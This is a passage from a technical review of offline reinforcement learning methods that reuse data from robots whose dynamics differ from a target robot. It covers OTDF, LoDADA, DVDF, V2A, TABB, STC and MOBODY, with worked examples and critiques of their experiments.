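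The paper also lists the average return of the target runs themselves, which makes a harder comparison possible. The next table covers altered limbs with expert target data, averaged over the three source grades:

| Robot | The five target runs | Plain mixing | OTDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 99.0 | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| Hopper | 100.0 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Walker2d | 99.0 | 16.3 | 47.5 |
| Ant | 97.8 | 32.1 | 79.7 |

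The halfcheetah policy had five nearly perfect runs to learn from but scored below 10. Across all 108 tasks, OTDF beat the average of its own target runs only twice, both times on walker2d with altered limbs and medium target data. Simply imitating the five runs might not work better, because a policy that copies them imperfectly can drift into states they never visited. The paper gives no scores for imitation or for training on target data alone, though Lyu and colleagues say that IQL couldn't learn a meaningful policy from the target data alone.

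### How much of OTDF's gain comes from the filter?

Lyu and colleagues varied the share of source data used to train the critic from 0% to 100% on halfcheetah and walker2d, with medium data from both the source and target environments. Neither extreme was ideal, and the best share differed between tasks. They used 80% for all tasks. Removing the weights $\exp(\hat d)$ made results worse on three of four tasks.

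The actor's constraint also matters. Without it, OTDF performed poorly on ant and hopper when the source data were medium-replay and the target data were expert. The best constraint strength $\beta$ ranged from 0.5 on the hopper with restricted joints to 2.0 on the ant. Under limb and joint changes, about 70% of the gain over plain mixing on the ant came from tasks with expert target data, as one would expect if the constraint mainly helped the actor copy the expert.

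With expert source data and altered limbs, OTDF scored a total of 393.0 over 12 tasks, compared with 298.1 for DARA and 236.9 for plain mixing. It did best on six of the tasks. Its whole lead over DARA came from the ant tasks, and DARA scored slightly higher in total on the other three robots (204.5 to 202.4).

### When an outlier takes a good match

Optimal transport has to move all of the source mass to the target, including the mass of transitions that fit nothing there. For example, suppose three source points lie at 0, 1 and 10 on a line and two target points lie at 0 and 1, with equal weights within each set and squared distance as the cost.

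Each source point sends out 1/3 of the mass, and each target point takes in 1/2. The cheapest plan sends the outlier at 10 to the target at 1, which then has room for only another 1/6. The source point at 0 goes to the target at 0. The source point at 1 sends half of its mass to the target at 1 and has to send the other half to the target at 0:

| Source point | Where its mass goes | Score |
|---|---|---|
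| 0 | 1/3 to 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/6 to 0 and 1/6 to 1 | −1/6 |
| 10 | 1/3 to 1 | −27 |

The source point at 1 is identical to a target point but is still penalized, because part of that target point is matched to the outlier instead. Without the outlier, both remaining points would score 0.

The penalty can even change the ranking. If the source point at 0 moves to −0.3, it no longer matches any target point exactly, but its score is −0.03 and the exact match at 1 still scores −1/6. The outlier also distorts OTDF's rescaling. In the original example the three weights would be 1, 0.99 and 0.37, so one extreme value makes everything else look almost equally good. (OTDF's cosine costs can't grow without limit as squared distances can, which should soften this effect.)

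Unbalanced optimal transport removes the requirement to match everything. As *Bi-level Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation* (2025) explains, it replaces the fixed totals with penalties for departing from them, so outliers can move only a little mass. In a simple version, each source point may go to its nearest target point at cost $c_i$, or reduce its mass $w_i$ below $1/n$ and pay a KL penalty of strength $\tau$:

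$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \sum_i\Big[w_i c_i+\tau\big(w_i\ln(n w_i)-w_i+\tfrac1n\big)\Big] \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_i=\frac1n\,e^{-c_i/\tau}$$

In the example, the costs are 0, 0 and 81. With $\tau=10$, the points at 0 and 1 keep their full weight, and the outlier keeps 0.03% of its weight.

*Transport or Discard*, presented at ICML 2026, criticizes earlier filters for only ranking transitions, which leaves someone to guess how many to keep. Its method, ROOT, applies unbalanced transport to source transitions, and its weights also fall exponentially with transport cost. Because the target sample is small, ROOT considers a set of plausible target distributions, not just the recorded one. It beat strong baselines on most of the D4RL tasks tested, without a separate threshold for each task.

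The user still has to choose a penalty strength such as $\tau$. A source point 3 units from the target data keeps 41% of its weight at $\tau=10$ but only about 0.01% at $\tau=1$. Zhu and colleagues list how to handle unequal mass in a principled way among the open problems in this area.

### LoDADA: comparing the datasets region by region

A mismatch may be confined to certain regions, as in the restricted hip example. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Xia, Yang and Xu, estimates the mismatch separately in each region.

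Their method, LoDADA, groups the target's next states into 30 or 50 clusters, which leaves about 100 to 170 target transitions in each. It assigns every source transition to the cluster nearest its next state, and discards those that are far from all of them. In each cluster, a classifier then learns to tell source from target transitions by their state and action alone. Its output $D$ is the estimated probability that a transition came from the target. If $A$ is the target's share of the cluster, the estimated mismatch of a source transition is

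$$d = -\ln\left(\frac{1-A}{A}\cdot\frac{D}{1-D}\right)$$

Suppose 1% of the transitions in a cluster come from the target. If the classifier outputs 1% for a transition, it detects no difference, and $d=0$. If it outputs 0.1%, $d=2.3$. The average $d$ over the cluster estimates a KL divergence.

Methods usually compare where similar states and actions lead, but LoDADA takes transitions that ended in similar places and uses a classifier to compare the states and actions they started from. The two comparisons are linked if states and actions have the same distribution in both datasets. Otherwise, a difference in behaviour can look like a difference in dynamics. For example, if the old policy reached a posture by striding and the new one reached it by shuffling, the classifier easily separates the transitions even if both movements still work.

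LoDADA keeps 90% of the source transitions in clusters with low divergence, 80% in the middle group and 70% in the group with the highest divergence. Removing more transitions lowered its scores. When training the critic, it gives the retained source transitions weights of 1 or more, with the largest weights on those that look most like target data. OTDF, by contrast, never gives a source transition more weight than a target one. LoDADA also uses OTDF's constraint on the actor.

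With medium source data and 5,000 medium target transitions, Xia and colleagues report these totals over 32 tasks with altered gravity or friction:

| Method | Total |
|---|---|
| LoDADA | 1207.1 |
| OTDF | 1007.1 |
| IGDF | 917.0 |
| IQL, plain mixing | 894.8 |
| DARA | 886.8 |
| BOSA | 826.3 |

LoDADA scored highest on 18 tasks. Nearly a quarter of its lead over OTDF came from one of them, halfcheetah at five times normal gravity, where it scored 71.1 and OTDF scored 24.0. On walker2d with doubled friction, plain mixing outscored LoDADA, 72.9 to 62.0.

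In another test, Xia and colleagues added different amounts of noise to different regions of the source data, and LoDADA's total was 29.3% higher than OTDF's. The test suits LoDADA particularly well because they defined the regions by clustering next states with the same algorithm that LoDADA uses.

In the ablations, LoDADA performed worse with 10 or 100 clusters than with a number in between. Replacing the classifiers with a simple distance lowered the aggregate score, as did removing the critic's weights or the actor's constraint. Adding the same constraint to the baselines did not eliminate LoDADA's lead. Performance held up fairly well with half of the target data, but fell noticeably with only 500 to 1,000 target transitions. It also fell when the target data came from a poor policy.

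### One weight for the whole source dataset

A simpler approach keeps every source transition and chooses a single weight $\lambda$ for all of them. *Provable Domain Adaptation for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Samples*, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{tar}}(Q)+\lambda\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{src}}(Q)$$

where each $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared Bellman error on one dataset. Chen, Zhang and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the best weight has a closed form that depends on the quality of the source data and the number of target samples.

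The trade-off is easy to see for a single state and action that is equally common in both datasets. Let $\xi$ be the squared difference between the source and target backups. Let $\varsigma$ be the variance of the target backup divided by the number of target samples. If the source dataset is so large that its own sampling error is negligible, the expected squared error of the combined estimate and its minimum are

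$$(1-\lambda)^2\varsigma+\lambda^2\xi, \qquad \lambda^*=\frac{\varsigma}{\varsigma+\xi}$$

Suppose the target backup has a standard deviation of 10 and there are 25 samples, so $\varsigma=4$. If the source backup is off by 4, then $\xi=16$ and the source should get 20% of the weight. If it is off by 1, the source should get 80%.

When some source transitions are right and others wrong, using a single weight for all of them is a compromise. Suppose the source is exact for half of the state-action pairs and off by 4 for the rest, with $\varsigma=4$ throughout. Ignoring the source gives an average squared error of 4. The best single weight, 1/3, reduces the error to 2.67 without identifying which transitions are false. Choosing the weight separately for each half reduces it to 1.6, but only if the method can tell the halves apart.

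The standard robots are deterministic, so one target transition is enough to determine the outcome of a state-action pair, and $\varsigma$ is zero. Source data matter for the pairs missing from the target data. For those pairs, the theory requires $\lambda$ to be positive because the source data are the only evidence.

IGDF and OTDF also include a dataset-level weight, though neither optimises it. Both draw half of every training batch from the target dataset. With 5,000 target transitions and a million source transitions, OTDF draws each target transition 200 times as often as each source transition. Its plain-mixing baseline samples the same way, so OTDF's gains over that baseline are in addition to any gains from this reweighting.

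### What each approach needs

| Method | Target data in its tests | Training for the selection step | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGDF | 10% of D4RL; later about 5,000 | Two encoders | Share to keep (25% or 75%) |
| OTDF | About 5,000 | None | Distance, share to keep (80%) |
| LoDADA | 5,000, and fewer in ablations | One classifier per cluster | Number of clusters, three shares to keep |

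OTDF and LoDADA also train a generative model of the target's behaviour policy to constrain the actor, so both still fit a network to the target data.

Xia and colleagues report that LoDADA takes longer than IGDF to prepare its data but is much faster than OTDF. The difference hardly matters for datasets of this size, since OTDF's matching takes five minutes and policy training takes hours. But the number of pairs to compare is the product of the two dataset sizes, so matching time would grow quickly with more target data.

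Choosing what share of the source transitions to keep is harder without a simulator. Wen and colleagues found that keeping 25% with IGDF suited halfcheetah and hopper, but when Lyu and colleagues ran IGDF with 5,000 target transitions, 25% worked poorly and they used 75%. The warehouse engineers could copy OTDF's 80%, but that number came from tests on simulated robots, and the right share depends on how many of the old transitions are no longer accurate now that the hips are worn. A transition can also match the target dynamics but record poor behaviour, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of IGDF.

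## Is a source transition useful just because its dynamics match?

Suppose the warehouse robot's old logs include an hour of random commands, during which it mostly lay on its side. Worn hips make little difference to a robot on the floor, so most of these transitions are still correct. Filters such as IGDF and OTDF would rank them highly, even though they show almost nothing about walking. The logs of skilled walking are far more informative, but some of the strides swing too far for the worn hips, and a strict filter would discard those strides.

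DVDF (dynamics- and value-aligned data filtering) ranks source transitions by their quality as well as by how closely their dynamics match the target's. Qiao and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 paper that also proves the standard bound on how much a policy's return can differ between two environments. They argue that earlier filters select for the wrong quantity, because a policy that is useless in both environments satisfies that bound perfectly.

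### A bound with a term for value

Qiao and colleagues instead bound how far the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best target policy:

$$J_{\text{tar}}(\pi^*_{\text{tar}})-J_{\text{tar}}(\hat\pi) \le \underbrace{\big|J_{\text{src}}(\hat\pi)-J_{\text{src}}(\pi^{\text{in}}_{\text{src}})\big|}_{\text{value}}+\underbrace{\frac{(2+2\gamma)r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_{s,a}D_{\text{TV}}(P_{\text{src}},P_{\text{tar}})}_{\text{dynamics}}+\epsilon_{\text{src}}$$

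Here $\pi^{\text{in}}_{\text{src}}$ is the best policy that takes only actions found in the source dataset, and $\epsilon_{\text{src}}$ is how far it falls short of the best possible source policy. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the multiplier on the dynamics term is 39,800, about twice that of the standard bound, so this bound, too, is useful only as a guide to design.

Filtering doesn't reduce the dynamics term as written. That term compares the two environments at the state and action where they differ most, and discarding data changes neither environment. Qiao and colleagues treat $\epsilon_{\text{src}}$ as a constant because the dataset is fixed, but a filter changes the dataset. If the filter keeps only steps with random actions, the learner may do as well as those steps allow. The value term is then zero and the performance loss appears in $\epsilon_{\text{src}}$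 instead, so data quality still matters, but partly through $\epsilon_{\text{src}}$ rather than the value term alone.

DVDF scores individual transitions using the advantage, $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Under the best in-data policy, the best logged action has an advantage of 0 and worse actions have negative advantages. The paper shows that the value term is at most the average of $-A$ over the source data, plus a remainder.

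The proof assumes that the learned policy takes each action that is better than the behaviour policy's average at least as often as the behaviour policy does, and each worse action no more often. Qiao and colleagues say that IQL's weighting meets this condition, but it doesn't always. For example, if three equally common actions have advantages of 1, 0.1 and −1.1 under the behaviour policy, IQL's weights with the paper's setting of $\beta=3$ change their shares to about 94%, 6% and 0.2%. The second action is better than average, but its share falls from a third to 6%. The policy still improves in this example, so the problem weakens the proof more than the idea behind it.

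### The hopper with a larger head

For their motivating test, Qiao and colleagues used 10% of hopper's medium data as the target dataset. The source dataset combined 500,000 random steps from the same hopper, which had no dynamics mismatch, with 500,000 expert steps from a hopper with a larger head. IGDF and DVDF each kept 25% of the source data. IGDF kept only random steps and its policy scored 39, while DVDF kept both random and expert steps and its policy scored 67.

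A third version ranked transitions by advantage alone. It kept mostly expert steps and scored between the other two. Expert data with moderately mismatched dynamics were therefore more useful here than random data with matching dynamics, and using both criteria worked best.

The test doesn't include a policy trained only on the target data. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SPOT scored 62.5 when trained on a tenth of hopper's medium data and no source data. They used a different algorithm and may have used a different tenth of the data, but the score of 67 may be only a small improvement over training without the source data.

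### How DVDF combines value and dynamics

DVDF first trains an offline algorithm on the source data to estimate advantages. Qiao and colleagues chose sparse Q-learning (SQL) over IQL because IQL tends to set $V$ too low. In the earlier example with the shuffle and the stride, the stride is the best logged action, so its advantage should be 0. IQL with $\tau=0.7$ sets $V$ to 28 instead of 60, which gives the stride an advantage of 32. This error matters because a filter compares transitions from different states, so it would rank the stride well above the best action in a posture where IQL got $V$ right.

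SQL fits $V$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}}\left[\mathbb{1}\{Q-V>-2\alpha\}\Big(1+\frac{Q-V}{2\alpha}\Big)^2+\frac{V}{\alpha}\right]$$

The indicator removes any action whose value is more than $2\alpha$ below $V$, so poor actions no longer lower $V$. With $\alpha=0.1$, it removes the shuffle, and $V$ is 58.2. On the simulated robots, SQL typically underestimated advantages and IQL typically overestimated them, but SQL's errors were smaller. DVDF also scored higher with SQL's advantage estimates on the four datasets where Qiao and colleagues compared the two.

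After rescaling the advantages to lie between 0 and 1, which we can write as $\tilde A$, DVDF adds them to a dynamics score $h$ from IGDF or OTDF:

$$g(s,a,s') = \lambda\,h(s,a,s')+(1-\lambda)\,\tilde A(s,a), \qquad \lambda=0.7$$

It keeps the best half of each source batch and uses $g$ to weight the critic's errors on those transitions.

Qiao and colleagues tested this on the standard halfcheetah, hopper, walker2d and ant, with source data from robots that had nearly immobile joints or altered limbs. Each total below covers 20 tasks:

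| Mismatch and target data | IQL, plain mixing | IGDF | IGDF with DVDF | OTDF | OTDF with DVDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted joints, 10% | 950.3 | 1001.6 | 1164.7 | 986.5 | 1172.3 |
| Altered limbs, 10% | 1008.6 | 1039.0 | 1198.7 | 1042.1 | 1156.3 |
| Restricted joints, 5,000 | 173.4 | 218.4 | 275.6 | 227.2 | 288.9 |
| Altered limbs, 5,000 | 298.5 | 310.2 | 356.6 | 331.8 | 373.5 |

(Three of the printed totals for 10% differ from the sum of their task scores by 23 to 28 points, which is too little to change the comparison.)

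With 10% of the target data, DVDF added 6 to 9 points per task. With 5,000 transitions, it added 2 to 3 points, and the policies still averaged less than 20. DVDF also raised the score of PSEC, which blends separately trained source and target policies, from 726.9 to 830.0 over 12 tasks.

If the gain comes from picking out good behaviour, it should be largest where the source data vary most in quality. The results fit this only loosely. With restricted joints and 10% of the target data, adding DVDF to IGDF raised the total score for the four medium-expert tasks by 86 points, but hopper alone contributed 49 of those. Medium-replay data are also very mixed, yet the gain there was only 3 points, compared with 33 on medium data, which come from a single policy.

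Part of the improvement may come from keeping more data. DVDF kept 50% of the source transitions, while the IGDF baseline kept 25%, and DVDF did worse when it kept only 25%. Varying $\lambda$, which weights dynamics against advantage, is a cleaner test because the share of transitions kept stays the same. Neither dynamics alone ($\lambda=1$) nor advantage alone ($\lambda=0$) was best on the four tasks tested, so the advantage probably helps.

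These experiments also lack a target-only baseline. On the nine tasks that Wen and colleagues used, DVDF's four totals with 10% of the target data are between 433 and 490, again below the 530.6 that IQL scored in their separate target-only runs. Adding DVDF to IGDF also raised the running time from about 7 hours to nearly 12, because DVDF trains SQL first.

### Actions that succeed only in the source

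DVDF measures advantage in the source, where an action may look good only because of the mismatch. At the ditch, a jump is worth 9 in the source and a safe step is worth 1, so their advantages are 0 and −8. If these were the extremes of the dataset, DVDF would rescale them to 1 and 0, and the jump, a false transition, would get the highest possible score for value.

Whether the combined score rejects the jump depends on how sharply $h$ separates the two. With $\lambda=0.7$, the jump's lead in advantage adds 0.3 to its score. The safe step can overcome this only if its dynamics score is at least $0.3/0.7\approx0.43$ higher. IGDF's scores range from 0.37 to 2.72, so a good encoder could provide that margin. But IGDF trains on easy negative examples, and it might give the jump 2.0 and the safe step 2.3. The totals are then

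$$g(\text{jump})=0.7\times2.0+0.3=1.70, \qquad g(\text{safe})=0.7\times2.3+0=1.61$$

If the source data contained nine jumps and nine safe steps, DVDF would keep all nine false jumps and discard every correct safe step. Advantage has even more influence in the OTDF version, where the rescaled dynamics scores span a range of only 1, so a gap of 0.43 is 43% of the range, compared with 18% for IGDF.

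Qiao and colleagues justify the weighted sum by noting that their bound also adds a value term to a dynamics term. But the bound adds two kinds of loss over a whole policy, so it doesn't imply that a high source advantage compensates for a next state that the target environment wouldn't produce. Requiring a minimum dynamics score first, and ranking only the remaining transitions by advantage, would prevent a high advantage from offsetting a low dynamics score.

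DVDF also tends to drop false transitions that make an action look too bad, which is helpful. For example, if a jump fails in the source but would succeed in the target, its source advantage is low. The false transitions that remain are mainly those that make an action look too good, and the actor is trained to favour those actions. Results on the larger-headed hopper show that this need not be disastrous when expert behaviour mostly carries over to the target. None of the experiments isolates actions that succeed only in the source.

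### Source data from several robots

Another problem arises when the source logs come from several environments. Suppose the warehouse has logs from two old robots, one of which carried a heavy battery. From the same posture, the heavy robot's best command is worth 40, and the light robot's best command, a different one, is worth 80. The recorded state doesn't include the battery's weight, so a single value function gives both robots the same $V$, near 80, and the heavy robot's best command gets an advantage of about −40. If the target robot is heavy too, the filter may discard the most useful data.

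Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Value Alignment and Assignment in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this value misassignment. Their method, V2A, estimates which dynamics produced each run before judging its actions. A recurrent network $q$ reads a whole run $\tau$ and compresses it into a code $z$. A second network $p$ has to predict every next state in the run with the help of that code:

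$$\max_{q,p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}}\left[\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(\cdot|\tau)}\Big[\sum_t\ln p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t,z)\Big]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\cdot|\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)\right]$$

The prediction task encourages $z$ to carry whatever distinguishes this robot's dynamics from the others'. The KL term keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve. V2A uses one code per run because the dynamics don't change during a run. It alternates between improving the two networks, then trains SQL with $z$ as an extra input, which gives an advantage $A(s,a,z)$. In the battery example, both robots' best commands now have an advantage near 0. The rest of the method works as in DVDF, with $\lambda=0.6$.

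In a first test on halfcheetah, the source dataset combined 500,000 expert steps from the target robot with 500,000 medium steps from a robot with a restricted joint. DVDF kept many of the medium steps and scored 46. V2A kept mostly expert steps and scored 63, well short of the expert's 100.

The main experiments mixed source data from four altered versions of each robot in equal parts, with 10% of a D4RL dataset as target data. These are the totals over 24 tasks:

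| Dynamics score | Without advantages | With DVDF | With V2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGDF | 1286.7 | 1374.7 | 1562.5 |
| OTDF | 1319.5 | 1395.9 | 1612.9 |

Plain mixing with IQL scored 1249.7. DVDF gained only 3 to 4 points per task, about half its gain with a single source robot and the same share of target data. V2A added another 8 to 9 points. Since V2A and DVDF differ mainly in the code $z$, the extra gain is good evidence that one advantage function for several robots is inaccurate on some of the data.

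The theory is less convincing. The bound for mixed sources assumes that all the source dynamics are close to some dynamics for which the learned policy is optimal, and that the policy stays close to every behaviour policy. Both conditions become harder to meet as the source data become more varied, and V2A is meant for varied data.

V2A doesn't solve the problem at the ditch either, because the code identifies the source robot, and jumping is the best action for a robot that always clears the ditch. V2A still relies on $h$ to detect that the target robot would fall in.

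### Valuing the next state in the target

Another way to judge a source transition is by how much its next state would be worth to the target robot. In *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering*, VGDF trains several models of the target dynamics to predict where a source action would lead. It values the predicted next states with the current critic and fits a Gaussian to those values. It then scores the source transition by the Gaussian's density at the value of the recorded next state, and keeps the top 25% of transitions.

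In the ditch example, accurate models predict a fall worth 0, while the recorded landing is worth 10, so VGDF rejects the jump. VGDF can keep a stride with a slightly wrong landing point if the robot is equally well placed afterwards. In a small grid world with different layouts in the source and target, DARC penalized several necessary moves, and its agent never left the first room. VGDF's agent reached the goal because those moves led to states with similar values in the target.

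The bell curve also lowers VGDF's scores where the models disagree. If the models' values have a standard deviation of 1, the curve's peak is 0.40, but with a standard deviation of 5 it is only 0.08. A transition whose value is 1.7 from the mean in the first case therefore scores higher than a perfect match in the second.

VGDF uses value only to measure mismatch, so a robot that flails on the floor in the same way in both environments gets an excellent score. The DVDF paper, by Qiao and colleagues, distinguishes VGDF's test of whether two next states are equally valuable from DVDF's test of whether the action was good. VGDF also needs new trials in the target environment. With a fixed source dataset and 100,000 live target steps, a version of VGDF with behaviour cloning had the highest return on four of six altered robots. However, 100,000 steps is 20 times the newer offline budget, and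 the learner chose its own actions.

*Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar comparison with fixed datasets. Its method, TABB, trains a predictor of the reward and next state on both datasets, then fine-tunes it on the target data. It also learns a value function $V$ from the target data alone. For each source transition it computes the mismatch between two Bellman targets:

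$$m = \Big|\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big)-\big(\hat r+\gamma V(\hat s')\big)\Big|$$

Here $\hat r$ and $\hat s'$ are the predicted reward and next state. The formula leaves out the learned codes that TABB uses to represent states. The transition's weight in the critic's loss is proportional to $e^{-m}$. If $V$ is 10 on the far side of the ditch and 0 at the bottom, the mismatch for the jump is 9, and its weight is about 0.01% of the weight of an exact match. The value function and the actor train only on target data.

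The paper is motivated by the fact that similar transitions can have very different returns. In its example, a hopper lifts its leg in the same way with a light or a heavy torso, but later falls only with the heavy one. That alone is no reason to exclude the early transition from a Bellman backup. If the next state is correct and $V$ is right for the target environment, the backup is correct, and later transitions account for the fall. The stronger argument is that a tiny difference in the next state can matter a lot near a fall, while a large difference elsewhere may not matter at all.

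A diagnostic test supports this. It replayed 10,000 source actions once each in the target simulator to find the true errors in their Bellman targets. The errors rose with TABB's mismatch on both tasks. OTDF's transport distance was a much worse guide to them. On walker2d with restricted joints, the errors fell as the distance grew, so choosing transitions with small distances would favour the more harmful ones. The test somewhat favours TABB, because TABB's mismatch estimates the same error that the test measures.

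TABB guarantees that the true error is at most $m+(1+\gamma L)\epsilon$, where $L$ limits how fast $V$ changes and $\epsilon$ is the predictor's largest error. With 5,000 target transitions, $\epsilon$ may be large exactly where the learner needs help. If the target data contain no jump, fine-tuning may leave the source's prediction in place. The mismatch is then near zero, so the false jump keeps its full weight.

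With 5,000 target transitions, TABB scored a total of 584.2 on 12 walking and running tasks, compared with 451.2 for the best competitor and 326.6 for plain mixing with IQL. On eight tasks in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen or a door, TABB scored 453.4, compared with 333.2 for the best competitor and 300.7 for plain mixing.

The ablations suggest that much of this comes from keeping source data away from the actor:

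| Task | Plain mixing | TABB, with source data for the actor | TABB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, altered limbs | 38.7 | 41.7 | 40.9 |
| Halfcheetah, restricted joints | 12.3 | 9.3 | 41.7 |
| Walker2d, altered limbs | 23.0 | 28.3 | 43.4 |
| Hopper, restricted joints | 58.7 | 23.4 | 64.6 |

With source data in the actor's training, the weighted critic did worse in total than plain mixing (102.7 to 132.7).

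TABB's scores also depended little on the source data. On halfcheetah with altered limbs and medium target data, it scored 44.0 whether the source data were medium, medium-replay or medium-expert, while plain mixing scored 30.0, 30.8 and 41.5. On the ant with restricted joints, again with medium target data, TABB scored 53.9, 54.4 and 51.7.

The printed loss may explain this. The weights in each source batch already add up to 1, but the loss also divides by the batch size, so with 256 source transitions per batch, the source data would have 1/256 of their usual influence on the critic. If the code follows the formula, TABB is close to target-only training, a baseline missing from the experiments.

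## Can mismatched transitions be corrected or replaced instead of discarded?

A filter can only select from existing transitions. Suppose the best gait for the worn warehouse robot is a quick shuffle that uses the full width of its new hip range. The robot had no reason to shuffle when its hips were healthy, so its old logs contain long strides, which no longer match its dynamics, and some standing and turning, which still do. The afternoon's logs contain only a clumsy version of the old walk. Even a perfect filter, which would discard the strides and keep the standing and turning, would leave the policy with no example of the shuffle.

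Penalties have the same limit because they change only the rewards of recorded transitions. *Cross-Domain Energy-Guided Diffusion Generation for Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against both approaches. *MOBODY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that a method confined to the recorded data may be unable to find the best policy if the data cover it poorly.

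### Keeping the movement and changing the action

Suppose the target robot carries a load that doubles its weight. In the source data, a motor command of 0.4 swings a leg forward 20 cm. The same command moves the heavier robot's leg only 10 cm, so the recorded transition doesn't match the target robot's dynamics. The heavier robot can still move its leg 20 cm with a command of 0.8, so changing the recorded command from 0.4 to 0.8 corrects the transition.

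*Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* builds its method, STC, on this idea. STC first trains an inverse model on the target data, which predicts the action from the state before and the state after:

$$\min_{f_{\text{inv}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{tar}}}\Big[\big\|f_{\text{inv}}(s,s')-a\big\|^2\Big]$$

For each source transition, the model gives a new action $\hat a = f_{\text{inv}}(s,s')$. Both recorded states stay as they were.

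The new action may earn a different reward, since these robots pay a small cost for large commands. STC trains a reward model $\hat r(s,a)$ on the target data and uses its slope at the old action to adjust the recorded reward:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r+\alpha\,\nabla_a\hat r(s,a)^\top(\hat a-a), \qquad \alpha=0.5$$

This avoids having to predict the reward of an unfamiliar action directly, but it can count forward movement twice. The recorded reward already includes the 20 cm of movement. In the target data, stronger commands go with more movement, so the reward model's slope may add a bonus for the same 20 cm. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by also giving MOBODY's reward model the next state.

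An inverse model trained on 5,000 transitions will sometimes be wrong. When STC corrected every source transition, performance improved in some environments and dropped sharply in others. STC therefore trains a forward model $f_{\text{fwd}}$, also on target data, to predict the change in state. It compares the prediction errors for the old and new actions:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{old}}=\big\|f_{\text{fwd}}(s,a)-(s'-s)\big\|^2, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{new}}=\big\|f_{\text{fwd}}(s,\hat a)-(s'-s)\big\|^2$$

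STC accepts the correction if $\varepsilon_{\text{new}}<\lambda\,\varepsilon_{\text{old}}$. In the example, the forward model predicts 10 cm for the old command and 20 cm for the new one. The errors are 100 and 0, so STC accepts the correction.

### When no action can produce the movement

If STC rejects a correction, it keeps the original source transition, on the expectation that the transition contains some useful shared behaviour. This is a problem when the target robot can't make the movement at all.

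Suppose the old logs also contain a command of 0.8 that moved the leg 40 cm. The heavier robot would need a command of 1.6 to do the same, but its motors accept at most 1, so suppose the inverse model returns 1. The forward model predicts 25 cm for that command and 20 cm for the original. The squared errors are 225 and 400, and with $\lambda=1$ STC accepts the correction. The dataset now pairs a command of 1 with a 40 cm movement, which the heavier robot cannot produce. If STC had rejected the correction, the dataset would have paired that movement with the original command of 0.8, which is even further from the 1.6 required.

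The same thing happens at the ditch. No command gets the worn robot across, so a false jump stays in the data whether or not STC accepts the correction. STC's check compares two errors without requiring either to be small.

The threshold can also be looser than the method's name suggests. The experiments use $\lambda=1$ or $\lambda=5$, and with $\lambda=5$, STC accepts a new action even if its squared error is almost five times the old action's.

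The theory doesn't show that correction helps, either. It assumes that the source and target dynamics differ by at most $\epsilon$ and that the inverse model adds a policy error of at most $\kappa$, then proves that the corrected data differ from the target data by at most $\kappa+\epsilon$. With a perfect inverse model, $\kappa$ is zero and the bound is $\epsilon$, the same as before correction.

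### STC's results

The main experiment tests STC on 24 tasks with altered gravity or limbs, using about 5,000 medium-quality target transitions and five random seeds. STC scored 1045.2 in total, compared with 818.1 for OTDF and 677.6 for plain mixing with IQL. It scored highest on 18 tasks. The hopper tasks accounted for 43% of its gain over plain mixing, but on halfcheetah with altered limbs it scored slightly lower than plain mixing.

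STC doesn't run on IQL, so part of its lead may come from the base algorithm. Setting $\lambda=0$, which switches off every correction, gives a fairer comparison. This version did worse on both tasks in the parameter study, which suggests the corrections themselves help.

With 100,000 target transitions, STC scored 66.1 on hopper with altered gravity, compared with 18.0 for plain mixing. Plain mixing did better on walker2d with altered limbs, scoring 75.6 to STC's 67.4.

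The paper also shows that the corrected actions are distributed more like the target actions. This is weak evidence that the corrections are right, because a model trained to output target actions will tend to produce actions that look like them, whether or not they cause the recorded movement. Replaying the corrected actions in the target simulator would test this directly.

### Learning the target's dynamics from both datasets

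MOBODY learns a model of the target environment and trains the policy on transitions that the model generates, which appear in neither dataset. Training the model on target data alone is difficult because there is so little of it, and training it on both datasets biases it towards the source. MOBODY therefore divides the model into parts that the two environments share and parts that they don't.

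A state encoder $E$ turns the state into a code $z=E(s)$. Each environment has its own action encoder, $g_{\text{src}}$ or $g_{\text{tar}}$, which computes how an action changes that code. A single transition function $T$ then turns the changed code into the next state:

$$\hat s'_{\text{src}} = T\big(z+g_{\text{src}}(z,a)\big), \qquad \hat s'_{\text{tar}} = T\big(z+g_{\text{tar}}(z,a)\big)$$

For the loaded robot, $g_{\text{src}}$ should map a command of 0.4 to the same effect that $g_{\text{tar}}$ assigns to a command of 0.8. $T$ can learn from a million source transitions what posture follows from that effect, so the target data are needed only to learn how strong each command is. This saves the most data when the mismatch is simple. The target encoder can also represent a mismatch that occurs only at ditches, but then it has to learn from the target data where the ditches are.

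Two extra training terms shape the codes. One pulls the changed code towards the code of the true next state. The other trains $T$ to reconstruct the original state when the action encoder outputs zero.

MOBODY starts simulated runs from states in both datasets and follows the current policy. It trains several dynamics models and lowers the reward where they disagree, much as MOPO does. The policy then learns from these runs, the target data, and the source data, whose rewards are corrected as in DARA, so it still trains on mismatched source transitions.

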